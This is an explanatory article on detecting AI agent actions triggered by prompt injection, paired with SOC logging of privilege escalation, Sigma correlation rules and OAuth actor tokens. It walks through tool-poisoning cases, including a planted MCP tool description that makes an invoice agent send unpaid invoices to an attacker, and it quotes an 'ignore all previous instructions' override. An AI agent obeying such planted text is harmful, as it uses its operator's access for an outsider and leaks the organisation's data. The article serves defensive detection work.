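# Logging and alerting on AI agent actions triggered by untrusted content

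## What happens when an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools like a mailbox or a customer database. It chooses and carries out actions over several steps. Agents read a lot of untrusted content, meaning text that neither the operator nor the user wrote or vouched for, such as web pages, incoming email, shared documents and the output of other companies' software. An attacker can place an instruction in that text, and an agent that follows it acts with whatever access its operator has given it. Logging and alerting on agent actions means recording what an agent did, and what it had read beforehand, in enough detail that a security team can notice an action caused by such an instruction and trace it to its source.

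According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), earlier generative AI produces text or images for a person to use, while an agent connects to software systems and can plan and act in them without human intervention. A misleading summary does harm only if a person reads and believes it, but a payment or email sent by an agent takes effect immediately.

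### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software carries out. This request, known as a tool call, contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments, for example a database search and the supplier to search for. The program that surrounds the model and runs its tool calls is called the harness.

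The cycle is easiest to follow in a real system. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

1. The user types a request. The harness combines it with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The result is the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens from them.
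3. The output is either an answer for the user or a tool call.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer in place of a tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each call because every new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. The prompt must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one pass, including both input and output. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter substitute and continues. An investigator who has only the last prompt of a long run may therefore find no trace of a web page that the agent read an hour earlier.

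Which party can keep the log depends on where the tool runs. The customer's own application runs most tools. Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the customer's application receives a response. An outside supplier may also run a tool.

*AgentSentry*, a paper on defending agents, puts the whole cycle into three functions. In the notation of *AgentSentry* (2026), *c* is the context (everything the model has in front of it, including earlier tool outputs and stored memory) and *o* is the state of the outside world that the tools can reach, such as an inbox or a file system. The model maps a context to an action:

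a = T_LLM(c)

The harness and the tools then make two updates:

c → T_int(a, c) and o → T_ext(a, o)

T_int adds the tool's output to the context, *c*, and T_ext applies the action's effect to the outside world, *o*. The action depends on all of *c*, regardless of who wrote each part. Business systems usually keep some record of changes to *o*. For example, a mail server logs the mail it sends. The context exists only inside the harness and is lost when the run ends unless someone has arranged to save it.

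### One stream for instructions and data

Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, every item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in marked blocks, but puts those blocks inside a user message, the same kind of message that carries a person's request. These labels influence the model, and training can strengthen that influence, but they are not enforced the way an operating system enforces file permissions, regardless of what a file contains.

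David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the December 2025 essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model can follow hidden instructions because it doesn't handle data and instructions separately. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A sentence in a supplier's email and a sentence in the developer's instructions go through the same computation, and either can shift the prediction.

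In SQL injection, an old weakness of websites, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares prompt injection to it because many weaknesses in applications built on language models also come from the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C accepts the similarity but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be fixed. With a parameterised query, the developer sets the command in advance, and the database treats anything a visitor types only as a value. Language models have no equivalent, and he argues that they may never get one. He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, and assume that this weakness can't be fully fixed.

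Detectors for suspicious text, training that ranks instructions above data, and markers around outside content all make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks limits outside the model matter more. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads mail from strangers could then do only what a stranger should be allowed to do. This is sound, but it rules out much of what companies buy agents to do, which is to read outside material and then act on internal systems. If a company accepts that combination, some injections will probably get through, and the security team will have to find them afterwards.

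### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Microsoft's guide to detecting prompt abuse gives the example of a user who tells the system to ignore all previous instructions and print a confidential text in full. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something it will later read. In David C's example, the user is a recruiter doing nothing unusual, and the attacker is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

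Indirect prompt injection can do more harm than the direct kind, and *AgentSys* (2026) gives three reasons. An innocent user can trigger the attack by asking the agent to fetch the wrong page. The agent often has powerful tools. And an attacker can put the same text in many pages or documents and so reach many agents without contacting any of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an attack by email, in which phishing messages carry instructions meant to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

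The damage depends on which tools the agent has. In a scenario from the Microsoft guide, a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI summariser for a summary. The attacker has added text after the # sign at the end of the link, telling the summariser to describe the article as highly negative. The summariser copies the full link into its prompt and produces a slanted summary. The harm is limited to that summary because the summariser sends no mail and runs no code. A browser does not transmit the part of a link after the # sign, so the instruction would be missing from the news site's server log and would appear only in a record of the prompt.

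When an agent has access to tools such as a mailbox and a database, text planted in what it reads can cause an injected action, which is something the agent does because of an instruction in untrusted content and without authority from its user or operator. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on the open web, lists steered behaviour, suppressed or falsified information, unintended actions and exposed private context among the possible results for agents that browse.

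### What a security team works with

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the organisation's logs and responds to attacks. A log record is an entry that a system writes when something happens. It typically gives the time, the account that acted, the operation, the object affected and whether the operation succeeded. There are too many records for people to read, so the SOC collects them from many sources in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, such as Microsoft Sentinel. The SIEM runs detection rules, which are stored conditions that can test only what has been logged. A simple rule might look for twenty failed logins to one account within five minutes, followed by a successful one. When the records meet the condition, the SIEM raises an alert, and an analyst works out whether an intruder guessed the password or its owner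 had forgotten it.

### The invoice agent

In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) set out an attack pattern that makes a good test case for logging, because every step of it resembles routine business. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making custom agents, to help its analysts handle invoices from vendors. The agent has three tools:

- a server for Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, with the master list of approved vendors;
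- a connector to Outlook, for correspondence with vendors;
- an "invoice enrichment" server that belongs to an outside supplier and checks bank details against an external reference database.

The two servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The team's service owner reviews the supplier's server and approves it for production without a separate security review.

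The attack uses the tool's description. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition includes a name, an optional display title, a natural-language description and a schema for the arguments. The description goes into the prompt, where the model uses it to work out when and how to call the tool, so whoever writes the description writes part of the agent's instructions.

A developer pushes an update to the enrichment server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now has an extra passage inside what looks like formatting guidance. The passage instructs the agent to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them, and attach the result to the enrichment call as an extra parameter, supposedly to check for fraud.

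The new text then takes effect without any action by the finance company. Copilot Studio takes each tool's name and description from the server and, according to Microsoft's product documentation, updates them automatically when they change there. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends that servers that support change notifications send one to subscribed clients, but a hostile server can ignore this. No person reads the altered description unless the company has arranged for such changes to trigger a new approval.

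Later, an analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier, and the agent's context now holds both the question and the altered description. The agent uses the analyst's permissions to collect the invoices, then sends the summary in the enrichment call. The supplier's server returns a plausible "validated" response and forwards the summary to an address the attacker controls. The answer looks normal to the analyst, and Microsoft notes that no alert may fire in default configurations. The attacker did not need a stolen password or a flaw in Copilot itself.

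The description counts as untrusted content even though the team had approved the server, because the team approved the earlier text and never saw the new one. The instruction was in the list of tools before the analyst typed anything, so a log that kept every tool result, such as emails and web pages, but left out the tool descriptions would miss it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft built the invoice case to illustrate the pattern and that the case does not describe a named victim. Microsoft writes that attackers used techniques of this kind against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it discloses no affected organisation, so the case is not evidence of how often such thefts happen or succeed.

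There is better evidence that agents obey hidden instructions. The Hacker News traces "tool poisoning" to the security firm Invariant Labs, which in April 2025 hid instructions in the description of a calculator tool and got the code editor Cursor to read a user's private SSH key (a login credential) and send it away. In August 2025 the MCPTox benchmark tested 20 leading models with poisoned tool descriptions from 45 real MCP servers. The highest success rate was 72.8 percent, on models that are now more than a year old. Invariant Labs also demonstrated an attack that didn't need a poisoned tool, in which instructions in a malicious issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, led an agent to leak the contents of private repositories.

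In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found a real theft that worked differently from the invoice case. The package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, had fifteen clean releases before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that copied every message to an attacker. The agents made the calls their users wanted and followed no planted instruction. A log of their prompts would have shown nothing wrong, whereas in the invoice case the evidence is in the prompt.

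### Cause and authority

Suppose the finance company learns a month later that its unpaid invoices have leaked. Its records may show a database query under an analyst's permissions and a call to an approved server. These entries are accurate but of little help, because the model's output drew on its whole context, which held the developer's instructions, the analyst's question, the descriptions of three tools and perhaps some vendor emails. To establish that the tool description triggered the query, investigators need to know what text was in the agent's context at that moment and where each piece came from.

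They also need to know what people had asked the agent to do. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as outside text gaining influence over an agent although the text's source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The analyst had asked about one supplier, and the operator had set the agent up to check bank details. Neither had asked it to send thirty invoices to another company, although the analyst's permissions allowed the agent to read them.

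Whether an action was authorised is a separate question from what caused it. If an employee tells an agent to follow the steps in a colleague's document, the document causes the actions, but the employee has authorised them. An agent may also take an unauthorised action because of a model error, with no attacker's text in its context. To distinguish these cases from the theft of the invoices, a log has to record which content caused the action and who, if anyone, authorised it.

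## How do security operations centres log privilege escalation and cross-domain access?

An agent acts through ordinary accounts and systems, so its actions appear in the logs that security teams already keep for people and programs. Security teams pay particular attention to privilege escalation and cross-domain access in these logs, because an intruder who has taken over one account often needs both to reach anything valuable. Privilege escalation occurs when a principal, the human or machine identity that a system authenticates and logs, gains or uses access rights it should not have. Cross-domain access crosses a boundary between directory domains, cloud accounts or tenants, or internet domains.

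### What a security record must contain

The standard reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures ("controls") that US federal agencies must apply and many companies adopt voluntarily. Control AU-2 lets each organisation choose which events to log. The organisation works out what its systems can log, selects a subset, explains why that subset would be enough to investigate an incident, and reviews the choice from time to time. AU-2's examples of events include password changes, failed logins, use of administrative privileges and query parameters. An organisation may decide against logging every file access because this could slow the system down.

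Control AU-3 sets the content. Every record has to establish:

- what type of event occurred;
- when it occurred;
- where it occurred;
- the source of the event;
- its outcome;
- the identity of any people, programs or objects involved.

The list does not include the reason for an event. AU-12 requires systems to generate records with the listed content for the selected events. Under AU-12(1), an optional addition, the organisation combines records from different components into one trail, with timestamps that agree closely enough to put the events in order.

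The key requirement for privilege escalation is NIST's AC-6(9), "Log the execution of privileged functions." These include creating system accounts, managing cryptographic keys, and disabling or altering security controls. NIST wants these logs because authorised users may misuse privileged functions, deliberately or by accident, and because outsiders may take over an account. An agent that follows a planted instruction most closely resembles an authorised user who misuses a function by accident, except that an outsider has deliberately caused the misuse.

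A further control, AU-6(8), calls for analysing the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters, on a separate system. An analyst often can't learn much from a command's name alone, because the same program that changes a user's telephone number may also make that user an administrator.

### Privilege escalation on Windows

Windows gives each type of security event a number. Six of them cover most of what a SOC needs to follow an escalation.

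| Event | What happens | What the record identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 4672 | An account logs on with sensitive privileges | The account, its session and the privileges |
| 4673 | A program tries to use a privilege for a system operation | The account, program, privilege and outcome |
| 4688 | A program starts | The account, the program and the program that launched it |
| 4728 | Someone adds a member to a global group | The person making the change, the new member and the group |
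| 4732 | Someone adds a member to a local group | The same |
| 4756 | Someone adds a member to a universal group | The same |

The last three differ in the group's scope. A global group, such as Domain Admins, contains accounts from one domain. A local group, such as Administrators, grants rights on one machine or within one domain. A universal group can contain accounts from any domain in a forest, which is a set of Windows domains that share a directory structure. Members of Enterprise Admins, normally a universal group, have authority over the whole forest.

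An intruder who controls an administrator's account might use it to add a dormant account to the Domain Admins group. The domain controller, the server that manages the domain's accounts and logins, would then log event 4728. This is the clearest single record of the escalation because it includes both accounts and the group.

Windows determines a session's rights at logon, so the intruder has to log on as temp-7 again to use the new ones. That produces event 4624, a successful logon, and event 4672. According to Microsoft's *4672(S): Special privileges assigned to new logon*, any one of a list of sensitive privileges triggers the second event. The list includes SeDebugPrivilege, which lets a program inspect other running programs, including the one that holds login secrets, and SeBackupPrivilege, which lets a program read files regardless of their permissions.

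Event 4672 also appears whenever a genuine administrator logs on, so an alert on every occurrence would be useless. The event is worth investigating when an account has never produced one before. It depends on the Audit Special Logon policy, and Elastic's *Audit Special Logon* gives the command to turn that policy on for both successes and failures. Microsoft says this category has no failure events, so auditing failures adds nothing. The same policy produces event 4964 when a member of a group on the organisation's own watch list logs on.

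Windows logs event 4673 later, when a program tries to use a privilege. It can reveal an unfamiliar program trying to use powerful rights, but busy machines produce it in large numbers and many teams collect it only from their most sensitive servers. Event 4688 shows which programs the intruder started. It includes a code for the type of access token each program received, which distinguishes elevated launches from ordinary ones. It omits the command line unless an administrator enables that separately. Without the command line, the SOC may know that PowerShell (the Windows command tool) ran but not which commands it was given.

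A logon ID links these records. Microsoft describes it as a hexadecimal number that helps match a logon to other recent events, such as event 4672. An analyst can start with the logon of temp-7, then use its ID to find the session's privileges and the programs it launched. The ID is unique only on one computer and only until that computer restarts, so the search must include the computer's name and a time range.

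### Linux and cloud records

On Linux, the sudo command lets a permitted user run another command with different rights, usually those of root, the all-powerful account. A sudo record looks like this:

`web01 sudo: alice : TTY=pts/0 ; PWD=/home/alice ; USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/sbin/usermod -aG wheel bob`

On the server web01, alice ran usermod as root from her home directory to add bob to the wheel group, whose members can use sudo on many Linux systems. The escalation is visible only in the command's parameters, because usermod is a routine tool for editing accounts.

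If alice uses sudo to open a root shell, the standard sudo log may contain only that one entry, whatever she types afterwards. An administrator can capture the programs she runs in that shell by setting a Linux audit rule that records every program that starts. These records include the current user ID and an audit user ID, which Linux sets at login and keeps when the user switches to root. Investigators can therefore still trace a file deletion by root to alice. A service that starts with the machine has no login, so its audit user ID is normally unset.

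In cloud services, escalation is usually a change to a role or policy. Microsoft's Entra ID, a cloud directory of accounts, records "Add member to role" in its audit log, with the person or application that made the change, the account that received the role and the role's name. A company can also make an employee eligible for a role without activating it, so the SOC needs records of both the assignment and the activation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records changes in CloudTrail, its log of requests to the service. Relevant entries include AddUserToGroup, which can give a user all of a group's rights, and AttachUserPolicy, which attaches a set of permissions directly to a user.

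### Three meanings of cross-domain access

In a company's internal network, a domain is a group of accounts and computers under common management. Two domains can have a trust, an arrangement in which one accepts logins from the other. Suppose factory.example trusts corp.example, and the intruder uses temp-7 to open a file server in factory.example. With Kerberos, the usual login protocol on such networks, this takes four steps:

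1. The intruder's computer asks a domain controller in corp.example for access to the file server. The controller can't issue a ticket for a server in another domain, so it issues a referral to factory.example and writes event 4769, a request for a Kerberos service ticket.
2. The computer presents the referral to a domain controller in factory.example.
3. That controller issues a ticket for the file server and writes its own event 4769, which shows that the account comes from corp.example.
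4. The computer presents the ticket to the file server, which writes event 4624 with the account's name and home domain.

Event 4769 records a request for a ticket, and event 4624 records the logon. A SOC that collects logs only from its domain controllers will see the requests but miss the logon on the server itself. Neither record is suspicious on its own, since a domain trust is meant to let users in one domain access resources in another.

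In AWS, the boundary is the account, and a company may have dozens, with separate ones for testing, payroll and customer data. A program in one account can enter another by calling AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials for a role there. CloudTrail records the caller, the source address, the role and a session name. Both accounts receive a copy of the record, linked by a shared event ID. The second account's copy identifies the caller by account number and an internal identifier, so an investigator may need the first account's copy to find a readable name.

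CloudTrail records later actions in the second account under the role. To find out who was using the role, the investigator takes the temporary access key's identifier from those entries and searches for the record of the AssumeRole call that issued the key. The session name is weaker evidence because the caller usually chooses it. CloudTrail doesn't log reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on data events, so the log may show that an intruder entered the account but not what they took.

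NIST notes in control AU-16, on logging between organisations, that the first system often records who made a request, while later systems record only that the request came from someone authorised. In an optional addition to the control, NIST asks organisations to preserve the person's identity throughout. AWS offers a source identity field for this purpose, which stays with a session when it moves from one role to another, but customers have to set it up.

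A tenant in Microsoft's cloud is one organisation's directory. Each Entra sign-in record lists the home tenant, where the account belongs, and the resource tenant, where it is requesting access. If the two differ, the sign-in has crossed a tenant boundary. Entra logs sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people, so a SOC that collects only the log for people will miss software that signs in under its own identity.

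The third meaning concerns internet domains such as example.com. Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and can record the time, user or machine, destination and amount of data. When the traffic is encrypted and the proxy doesn't decrypt it, the record usually includes the site's name but not the full address or the content. Domain Name System (DNS) logs show which machine looked up which name. A lookup does not prove that a connection followed, and a machine that has stored an earlier answer may connect again without another lookup.

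In the invoice case, the agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, so its call to the enrichment server may bypass the finance company's proxy. The supplier's server then forwards the stolen summary from its own network, where the company has no logs.

### Where the records fit in ATT&CK

SOCs commonly label their rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains from reports of real intrusions. A tactic is an attacker's aim, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The group and role changes above fit the technique Account Manipulation, and abuse of sudo fits Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism. Both techniques come under the tactic Privilege Escalation.

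Cross-domain access can fall under several tactics. A logon from corp.example to a server in factory.example fits Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves between systems inside a victim's environment. An AssumeRole call can fit Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation, depending on whether the attacker wanted a different account or stronger rights. Traffic to an outside domain may be Command and Control if the attacker is sending instructions to a compromised machine, or Exfiltration if stolen data is leaving, and the proxy record can look the same in both cases.

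A label such as Privilege Escalation describes what an event would mean if an attacker had caused it. A manager who adds a new colleague to Domain Admins produces the same event 4728 as an intruder who adds an account. The labels still help a SOC find gaps in its coverage, for example when it has forty rules for Privilege Escalation and none for Lateral Movement.

### A complete rule in Sigma

Each SIEM has its own query language, so a rule written for one won't run on another. Sigma is an open, vendor-neutral format that lets an analyst write a rule once and use a converter to translate it into a particular SIEM's query language. SigmaHQ, the project's main repository, offers more than 3,000 rules, mostly for conventional attacks. Rules written specifically for agents are covered in a separate literature.

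The early format could combine records only in limited ways, such as counting those that matched. An update in August 2024 added correlation rules, which allow more sophisticated combinations, according to Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0*. The following example looks for the pattern in the intrusion by temp-7, where a new administrator then reaches a second domain.

```yaml
title: New administrator logs on in a second domain
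status: experimental
description: Admin group change, then a logon across a trust
tags:
    - attack.privilege-escalation
    - attack.lateral-movement
correlation:
    type: temporal_ordered
    rules:
        - new_administrator
        - second_domain_logon
    aliases:
        principal:
            new_administrator: MemberSid
            second_domain_logon: TargetUserSid
    group-by:
        - principal
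    timespan: 24h
falsepositives:
    - A new administrator starting work
level: high
---
title: Account added to an administrators group
name: new_administrator
logsource:
    product: windows
    service: security
detection:
    selection:
        EventID:
            - 4728
            - 4732
            - 4756
        TargetSid|endswith:
            - '-512'
            - '-519'
            - '-544'
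    condition: selection
---
title: Logon to factory.example from corp.example
name: second_domain_logon
logsource:
    product: windows
    service: security
detection:
    selection:
        EventID: 4624
        LogonType:
            - 3
            - 10
        TargetDomainName:
            - 'CORP'
            - 'corp.example'
        Computer|endswith: '.factory.example'
    condition: selection
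```

The file contains three rules, separated by lines of three hyphens. The last two each describe a single record, and the first combines them.

In the rule's opening lines, `title` and `description` are for the analyst who receives the alert. `status: experimental` means the rule has had little testing, and `tags` lists the two ATT&CK tactics.

The correlation's `type: temporal_ordered` setting requires the group change to come before the logon, as listed under `rules`. The two records store the account's security identifier (SID) in different fields, so `aliases` defines a common name, `principal`, for `MemberSid` in the first record and `TargetUserSid` in the second. A SID is a code that Windows assigns to each account and keeps even if the account is renamed. `group-by` requires the two SIDs to be identical, and `timespan` allows at most 24 hours between the events.

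**The closing lines of the first rule.** `falsepositives` tells the analyst about a likely innocent explanation, and `level` sets the alert's priority.

In the group-change rule, `name` is the label that the correlation uses to find the rule, and `logsource` limits the rule to the Windows security log. A record must satisfy every field in `selection`, but any value listed under a field will do. The rule therefore matches any of the three group events if the group's SID ends in 512 (Domain Admins), 519 (Enterprise Admins) or 544 (Administrators). Numbers work better than names because Windows translates group names into other languages. `condition: selection` makes the rule match whenever a record passes these tests.

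For the second logon, `title`, `name` and `logsource` work as before. The event must be a successful logon of type 3 (over the network) or type 10 (remote desktop). `TargetDomainName` gives the account's home domain, and `Computer` gives the machine that wrote the record, which must be in factory.example. Microsoft notes that Windows may write a domain in a short form, or as a full name in upper or lower case. Sigma ignores case by default, so two entries for the home domain cover all three forms. `condition` again applies the selection.

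The rule misses some intrusions. If the intruder adds a whole group to Domain Admins, `MemberSid` contains the group's identifier, which will never match a person's logon. The rule also can't work unless the SIEM receives logs from both domains. An intruder who waits two days will escape the 24-hour limit, but a much longer limit would flag more administrators doing ordinary work.

### How correlation joins the records

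The calculation behind this rule is simple. Let *k* be the principal in a record, *t* its time and *W* the length of the window. A group change (record 1) and a logon (record 2) produce an alert when:

k₁ = k₂ and 0 < t₂ − t₁ ≤ W

If temp-7 joins Domain Admins at 09:02:11 and logs on to the server in factory.example 38 minutes and 26 seconds later, at 09:40:37, the SIEM raises an alert because the SIDs in the two events match. A logon by another account at 09:41 would not trigger the alert because its SID would be different.

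Commercial systems use much the same method. In Google Cloud's *Match section syntax*, an analyst names the fields that must match, such as the user or IP address, and the period in which the events must occur. Humio's *Correlate AWS Federation Token Generation with Console Logins* uses a query to find a request for temporary AWS credentials followed within 60 minutes by a login to the web console under the same user name.

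The fields a rule matches on affect what it can catch. Roth (2023), in *Sigma*, wrote an early correlation rule for password guessing. The first stage looks for at least ten failed logins to one account from one IP address within ten minutes. The second looks for a successful login to that account within ten minutes, from any address. An attacker who guesses the password on one machine and logs in from another still triggers the alert. An owner who forgets the password and fails repeatedly before logging in also triggers it, which Roth lists as an expected false positive.

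Joining alerts by host helps when an intruder changes accounts. Bousseaden, writing for the security company Elastic, matches the IP address of the machine in one alert with the source address in another. If a laptop triggers a malware alert and a server then reports a suspicious connection from that laptop's address, the two alerts may belong to one intrusion. These matches can be wrong, though, because a network may reassign addresses and many machines can share one. Bousseaden also uses "cross-domain" in a fourth sense, for rules that combine different kinds of data, such as email and network records.

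A rule that matches events by time can miss them when clocks disagree or logs arrive late. If the file server's clock runs five minutes slow, a logon two minutes after the group change will seem to come before it, and a rule that requires the group change to come first will miss it. This is the practical reason NIST requires timestamps to agree within a set tolerance. Cloud logs can also reach the SIEM several minutes late, so a rule that runs every five minutes has to look back more than five minutes or it will skip some records.

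Sigma's portability also has limits. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, the documentation for one SIEM, lists support for `temporal_ordered`, the correlation type used in the example. AlphaSOC, another detection product, supports the unordered version but not the ordered one. A team using AlphaSOC could drop the order requirement, but the rule would then also fire when an administrator visits factory.example in the morning and joins a new group in the afternoon.

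Matching events by principal depends on how well the logs identify each user. One employee may have a SID in Windows, an email address in Entra and a separate user name in AWS, so the SIEM needs a table that links them. A shared account causes the opposite problem, because it makes several people look like one. NIST suggests recording the individual behind each use of a group account. If a company runs an agent for fifty analysts under one service account and records only that account, a rule that groups by principal will combine all their activity.

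## Why does an injected action look legitimate in ordinary logs?

Before carrying out a request, a system normally authenticates the principal that sent it and checks that the principal is authorised to perform the operation. An agent that follows a planted instruction passes both checks because it presents valid credentials and requests something its operator has allowed it to do. The log accurately records a successful operation by a known account, but it omits the person whose words caused the request.

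### The confused deputy

Software had this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The operators let the compiler write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file, so the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

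The same thing can be put in symbols. Let R(p) be the set of operations that principal *p* may carry out. An attacker *m* plants an instruction, and the agent *g* sends a request *x* because of it. The agent is a confused deputy when:

x ∈ R(g) and x ∉ R(m)

A file server can check whether an agent has permission to make a request, but not whether the author of the text that prompted the request does, because nothing in the request identifies that author. David C's preferred rule would allow only requests that both the agent and that author are permitted to make. To enforce it, the harness would have to keep track of who wrote the text.

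Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares an assistant in this position to a suid binary, a Linux program such as sudo that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The comparison fits the assistant's privileges but makes its logging look better than it is. Linux's audit user ID still identifies whoever ran sudo, but the sender of an email has no account on the system, and the agent's request carries no ID that traces back to the sender.

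An injected action breaks no privilege boundary in the technical sense, so many of the events that a SOC watches for, such as failed logins, denied requests and group changes, never occur. Writers on these attacks still speak of privilege escalation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses the term for an attack in which an outside email made an assistant leak internal data. The term fits the attacker, who reached data that had been out of reach. But Windows and Entra record the rights of accounts, and the assistant's account had the same rights before and after the attack.

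### New rights, excessive rights and borrowed rights

An agent can misuse access in three ways, and they leave different records.

| What happens | Example | What ordinary logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains new rights | A planted instruction makes an agent with directory tools add its own account to Domain Admins | A group change, event 4728, made by the agent's account |
| The agent uses excessive rights it already had | A calendar bot that needs one person's diary reads everyone's | Successful reads and no change of rights |
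| An attacker with few rights borrows the agent's | A supplier's email makes a finance agent open the payroll file | A successful read by the agent or its user, and no entry for the supplier |

Conventional rules for privilege escalation catch the group change but miss the other two actions, which look like ordinary work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives two examples of overly broad permissions, the calendar bot and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Its guidance uses "privilege compromise" for any agent with more access than its function needs, whether the access came from a misconfiguration, a broad grant or an inherited role. The term is useful in an access review, but it covers both an event that a log can show and a condition that may have existed since the agent was installed.

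Attackers who borrow an agent's permissions often benefit from the agent having more than it needs. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Narrower file permissions would have protected the logs. But an agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them, and an attacker can borrow that permission however carefully the company has limited the others.

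### The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance

The guidance, dated May 2026, is a joint publication of six agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries. The Australian centre wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main scenario on privileges is about procurement:

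1. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully written requests, gets the use of the agent's privileges.
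4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and no alert fires.

The agencies call this a confused deputy. They write that the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection" because the actions take place under a trusted agent's identity. An auditor would expect to see the procurement agent approve a payment, so the first sign of trouble may be a vendor asking why its money went elsewhere. The scenario is invented, so it does not establish how long such a delay would last.

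Stolen agent credentials can produce similar log entries. Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, which an attacker can steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or protects them badly. The attacker then sends requests directly to the target system, without going through the model, and the system logs them under the agent's name. If the harness keeps its own log, an investigator can tell the two apart, because only an injected action has a matching tool call there.

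The agencies recommend that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. This helps against an attacker who has copied an old token, but not against injection, because the agent following the planted instruction holds the real key and will supply the proof.

### Whose name goes in the log?

How the agent signs in strongly affects what an investigator can learn from an ordinary log. Suppose Dana, a finance analyst, asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email. A hidden instruction in the email makes the agent open the payroll file as well. The file server records this in one line, which has four common versions, shown here in a simplified format.

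If the agent uses Dana's own session, for example by working in her browser while she is signed in, the line is:

`10:22:31 user=dana action=read file=payroll.xlsx result=success`

The log entry looks the same as if Dana had opened the file herself, so the investigator can't see that an agent did it and may suspect her. If the agent runs in a supplier's cloud, an unfamiliar network address or application name may reveal it, but neither clue appears if the agent runs in her own browser.

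If the agent signs in with a shared service account, the line is:

`10:22:31 user=svc-finance action=read file=payroll.xlsx result=success`

Now the investigator loses Dana, and also the particular agent if several use the account. The time of the entry can be compared with the harness's own log, but when fifty analysts are using the agent, several runs may fit. The arrangement also creates a confused deputy without any attacker. To serve all fifty analysts, the account needs every right that any of them needs:

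R(svc-finance) ⊇ R(analyst₁) ∪ … ∪ R(analyst₅₀)

Dana can therefore read files through the agent that she could not open herself, unless the harness checks her permissions separately.

If the agent has an identity of its own, the line is:

`10:22:31 user=agent-invoice-03 action=read file=payroll.xlsx result=success`

The six agencies recommend that each agent be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, and that the organisation keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. A SOC can then list everything agent-invoice-03 has done and disable it without stopping the others. The logs still don't identify Dana, unless the agent works only for her.

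The fourth arrangement names both of them. It uses OAuth, the family of standards by which a person lets an application act for them without giving it their password. One of these standards, RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2020, defines how a program exchanges one token for another:

1. Dana signs in, and the harness receives a token with her as its subject.
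2. The harness sends that token to the company's authorisation server, together with a second token that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks whether the agent may act for Dana. If so, it issues a new token for the file server.
4. The agent presents the new token when it opens a file.

The relevant part of the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "scope": "files.read",
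  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-invoice-03" }
}
```

`aud` is the system that should accept the token, `scope` limits what the token allows, and `sub` is the person on whose behalf the request is made. `act`, the actor claim, identifies the party acting for that person. If agent-invoice-03 hands the work to another agent, another token exchange can put the new agent in `act` and nest the old one inside it, so the token still records both. Under the standard, a system must base its access decisions on the current actor and ignore the nested ones, which are only informational.

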